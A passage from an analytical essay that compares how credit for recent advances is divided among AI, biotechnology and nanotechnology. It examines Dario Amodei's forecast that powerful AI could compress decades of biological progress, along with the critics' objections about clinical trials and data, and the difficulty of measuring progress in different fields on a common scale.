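Stanford University, by contrast, treats AI as a single foundational technology that speeds up other sciences, and counts protein structure prediction among AI's contributions. Bender's objection is weaker now that one language model can translate, write code and prove theorems, tasks that once each needed their own program. But AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is still a specialised program.

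Five achievements show how much the rule for assigning credit matters. Under credit by method, an achievement belongs to the field that supplied the new technique. Under credit by problem, it belongs to the field whose problem it solved. Under credit by size, anything that works at about 1 to 100 nanometres belongs to nanotechnology, and everything else is credited by method.

| Achievement | Credit by method | Credit by problem | Credit by size |
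|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's protein structures | AI | Biotechnology | Nanotechnology |
| Enzymes designed with AI | AI | Biotechnology | Nanotechnology |
| A nanomaterial found by AI screening | AI | Nanotechnology | Nanotechnology |
| An mRNA vaccine in lipid nanoparticles | Biotechnology | Biotechnology | Nanotechnology |
| The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | AI | Mathematics | AI |
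| Ranking by number of credits | AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology | Biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI | Nanotechnology, AI, biotechnology |

Each rule for assigning credit puts a different field ahead. The list is deliberately full of borderline cases, so the counts are not evidence about the fields, but some of the most famous recent advances are borderline. Crediting each advance to the field whose problem it solves especially lowers AI's count, because AI is a general tool that mostly solves problems in other fields.

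When an achievement depends on two fields, people have to choose a convention for dividing the credit. Almost nothing of AlphaFold would remain if either field's contribution were removed. DeepMind trained it on structures that biologists had measured, and without the program they would still have to measure each new one. If each field were credited with everything that would be lost without it, the shares would add up to more than the whole. It is also unclear how far back to trace the contributions. Stanford's reviewers point out that cheaper chips cut the cost of DNA sequencing, and that new materials may lead to more efficient chips, which would make AI cheaper to train.

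### Can AI compress a century of biology?

If AI can greatly speed up biology, the present ranking may matter less than which field drives the others. The best-known case for a large speed-up comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has worked in biology and neuroscience. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) defines "powerful AI" as a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could work alone for days or weeks, and could direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His forecast of 5 to 10 years begins only when such a system exists.

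From there, the argument has five steps:

1. Powerful AI would do everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments, directing people or robots to run them, and inventing new methods. It would not merely analyse existing data.
2. A tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are broad tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene editor CRISPR.
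3. A shortage of talent holds these discoveries back, so many more brilliant researchers could make them at least ten times as often.
4. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.
5. Most other progress in biology and medicine follows from these discoveries, and clinical trials need not hold it up for long.

Ten times the usual rate for 5 to 10 years gives 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei called the "compressed 21st century".

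The result depends heavily on the last step. If major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5, or 5.5 times as fast. At that rate, 5 to 10 years would produce roughly 27 to 55 years' worth of progress. Overall progress would be ten times as fast only if everything else sped up as much as the discoveries.

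Amodei gives three reasons to think that talent is the limit. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists, for example, had known of CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene editor. Successful projects were also often small and poorly supported. These reasons are suggestive, but they come from looking back at successes. A famous discovery also makes it easier to get money and good students for the next one. Part of the delay with CRISPR was due to a lack of data, because biologists recognised it as a defence against viruses only after they could match its sequences to viral DNA in databases.

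#### Slow experiments, poor data and regulation

Amodei agrees with his critics that biological experiments are slow. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and human ones take years, so he forecasts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and some repetition is unavoidable. Some people think he is too cautious, since powerful AI could build still better AI. He expects that to happen, but thinks that limits other than intelligence would reduce its effect.

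Amodei also accepts that biology lacks clean data, and he knows the complaint that AI trained on bad data gives bad answers. He replies that a virtual biologist could run the experiments needed to get better data. That works only where a good experiment exists, and Scannell complains that diseases such as Alzheimer's lack good laboratory models. Amodei hopes that AI will produce better ones, but checking whether a new laboratory model predicts what happens in patients requires results from patients.

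On regulation, Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. A drug with a large effect needs fewer patients and can be approved faster. He cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which took nine months and in his view should have taken about two, and he assumes future drugs will take about a year each. Critics can answer that those trials were unusually quick because infections were common, and that a trial of a drug to prevent dementia would be slow however well the drug worked. Amodei concedes a similar point in a footnote about ageing, where he says scientists might double the human lifespan within the decade without yet being able to know it.

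Suppose discoveries come at ten times the old rate for a decade, and no time is needed for laboratory work between a discovery and the first human dose. If testing and approval take eight years, as they typically have, only discoveries from the first two years reach patients within the decade, and patients get 20 years' worth of progress at the old rate. If testing and approval take one year, patients get 90 years' worth. Over five years instead of ten, patients would get nothing with the eight-year delay and 40 years' worth with the one-year delay. Speeding up trials therefore matters about as much to Amodei's forecast as powerful AI does.

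Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics that trials are the bottleneck, but object that sceptics tend to stop there. They ask what prevents more testing by computer simulation and how regulators might work differently.

#### What has changed since 2024

In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeated Amodei's definition of powerful AI and said it could be one to two years away, or considerably further off. By November his forecast sounded firmer. In a clip quoted in *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026), Amodei says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past", and he thinks this will take less than a decade. *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (EconoTimes, 2026) traces the forecast to a video for investors in Anthropic's share offering and notes that the 2024 version depended on powerful AI arriving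 first.

The forecast dates have hardly changed. The 2024 essay gave 7 to 12 years, or 2031 to 2036, as an optimistic case in which AI developed on an aggressive schedule. The newer forecast, "less than a decade" from November 2026, also ends in 2036, but it is presented as the expected outcome.

According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review called the new forecast impossible because a drug typically spends seven years in human testing. The magazine added that no technology company has ever created a successful drug company. Google's offshoot Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November but has not begun a human trial. "Impossible" is too strong for any one drug, since a medicine that entered trials by late 2029 could finish by late 2036 even at the usual pace. The objection is much stronger for four huge groups of diseases, each with many causes, because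 researchers would need to have most of the right molecules within about three years.

People closer to drug development expect less. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, told the magazine that AI is "creeping into everything we are doing every day". Pfizer wants to take twice as many promising drugs successfully through late-stage trials, which would be a remarkable improvement but well short of tenfold. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations and the company's own work on rare childhood muscular dystrophies, and acknowledges that its model Claude must improve further to realise AI's potential in medicine. Both sides have commercial interests. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* (2026) reports that experts think drug discovery could be lucrative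 for Anthropic, while Pfizer is unlikely to want its investors to think that a software company could replace it.

This dispute is the easiest of the five to settle, though it will take years. If Amodei is right, drugs designed with AI should soon start passing Phase II more often than other drugs, which they had not done in IQVIA's data. Some should also work so well that regulators approve them within a year or two of the first human dose. If neither has happened several years after powerful AI arrives, the fifth step of his argument is wrong.

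Nanotechnology might benefit sooner than medicine if talent is the limit. An experiment that places atoms on silicon needs no patients or regulatory approval, and researchers can see immediately with a microscope whether it worked.

### Specialists, outsiders and a common scale

Specialists know which obstacles remain in their own field, while outsiders mostly see its announcements, yet specialists are not always more pessimistic. Boshoff is more pessimistic than Amodei, but Amodei also has inside knowledge of biology, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, was astonished by how fast his field moved. Stanford University's review, written by academics about their own subjects, is broadly optimistic. Its editors find this unsurprising, since people seldom give their careers to a technology they expect to fail.

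Announcements mislead in a predictable way, because a reader who follows only announcements will overrate whichever field makes the most of them. In 1989, two chemists at the University of Utah told a press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion at low temperature. Advisers called the discovery too important to leave to scientists alone, and then other researchers found serious flaws in the measurements. Stanford's reviewers also noticed a "frontier bias" in the people who asked them for briefings, who tended to overlook useful older technology in favour of whatever was newest. Somebody could correct for this by listing each field's announcements for a year and checking a decade later which had led to a working product.

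The Stanford review is close to the kind of panel that could compare fields fairly, because leading researchers cover each of its ten technologies, but it doesn't rank them. The chapters are in alphabetical order, and the editors decline to call any field more important than another. Nanotechnology has no chapter, though some of its products appear under materials science. The categories also change between editions. Quantum computing, which used to be part of the semiconductor chapter, now has its own, and lasers no longer have one.

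The reviewers describe pace differently from field to field. For semiconductors, they use Moore's law, a steady improvement over time that they think is ending or has already ended. For solar cells and LED lighting, they note that analysts usually plot cost against manufacturing experience instead of time. The two scales can give very different impressions. If cost falls by 20% every time total output doubles, and output doubles every year, cost falls by 20% a year. If output doubles every five years, cost falls by only 4.4% a year, although manufacturers learn just as much from each doubling. For clocks and crops, the reviewers describe long periods of little change and sudden jumps. Smil's average of about 2% a year for American corn is compatible with such jumps.

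This seems a sensible way to describe ten different fields, but it doesn't support any claim about which is advancing fastest. The foreword includes a bolder claim about all of them together: "Never have so many technologies changed so much so fast." That may be true, but checking it would require a common scale, which the rest of the review doesn't use.
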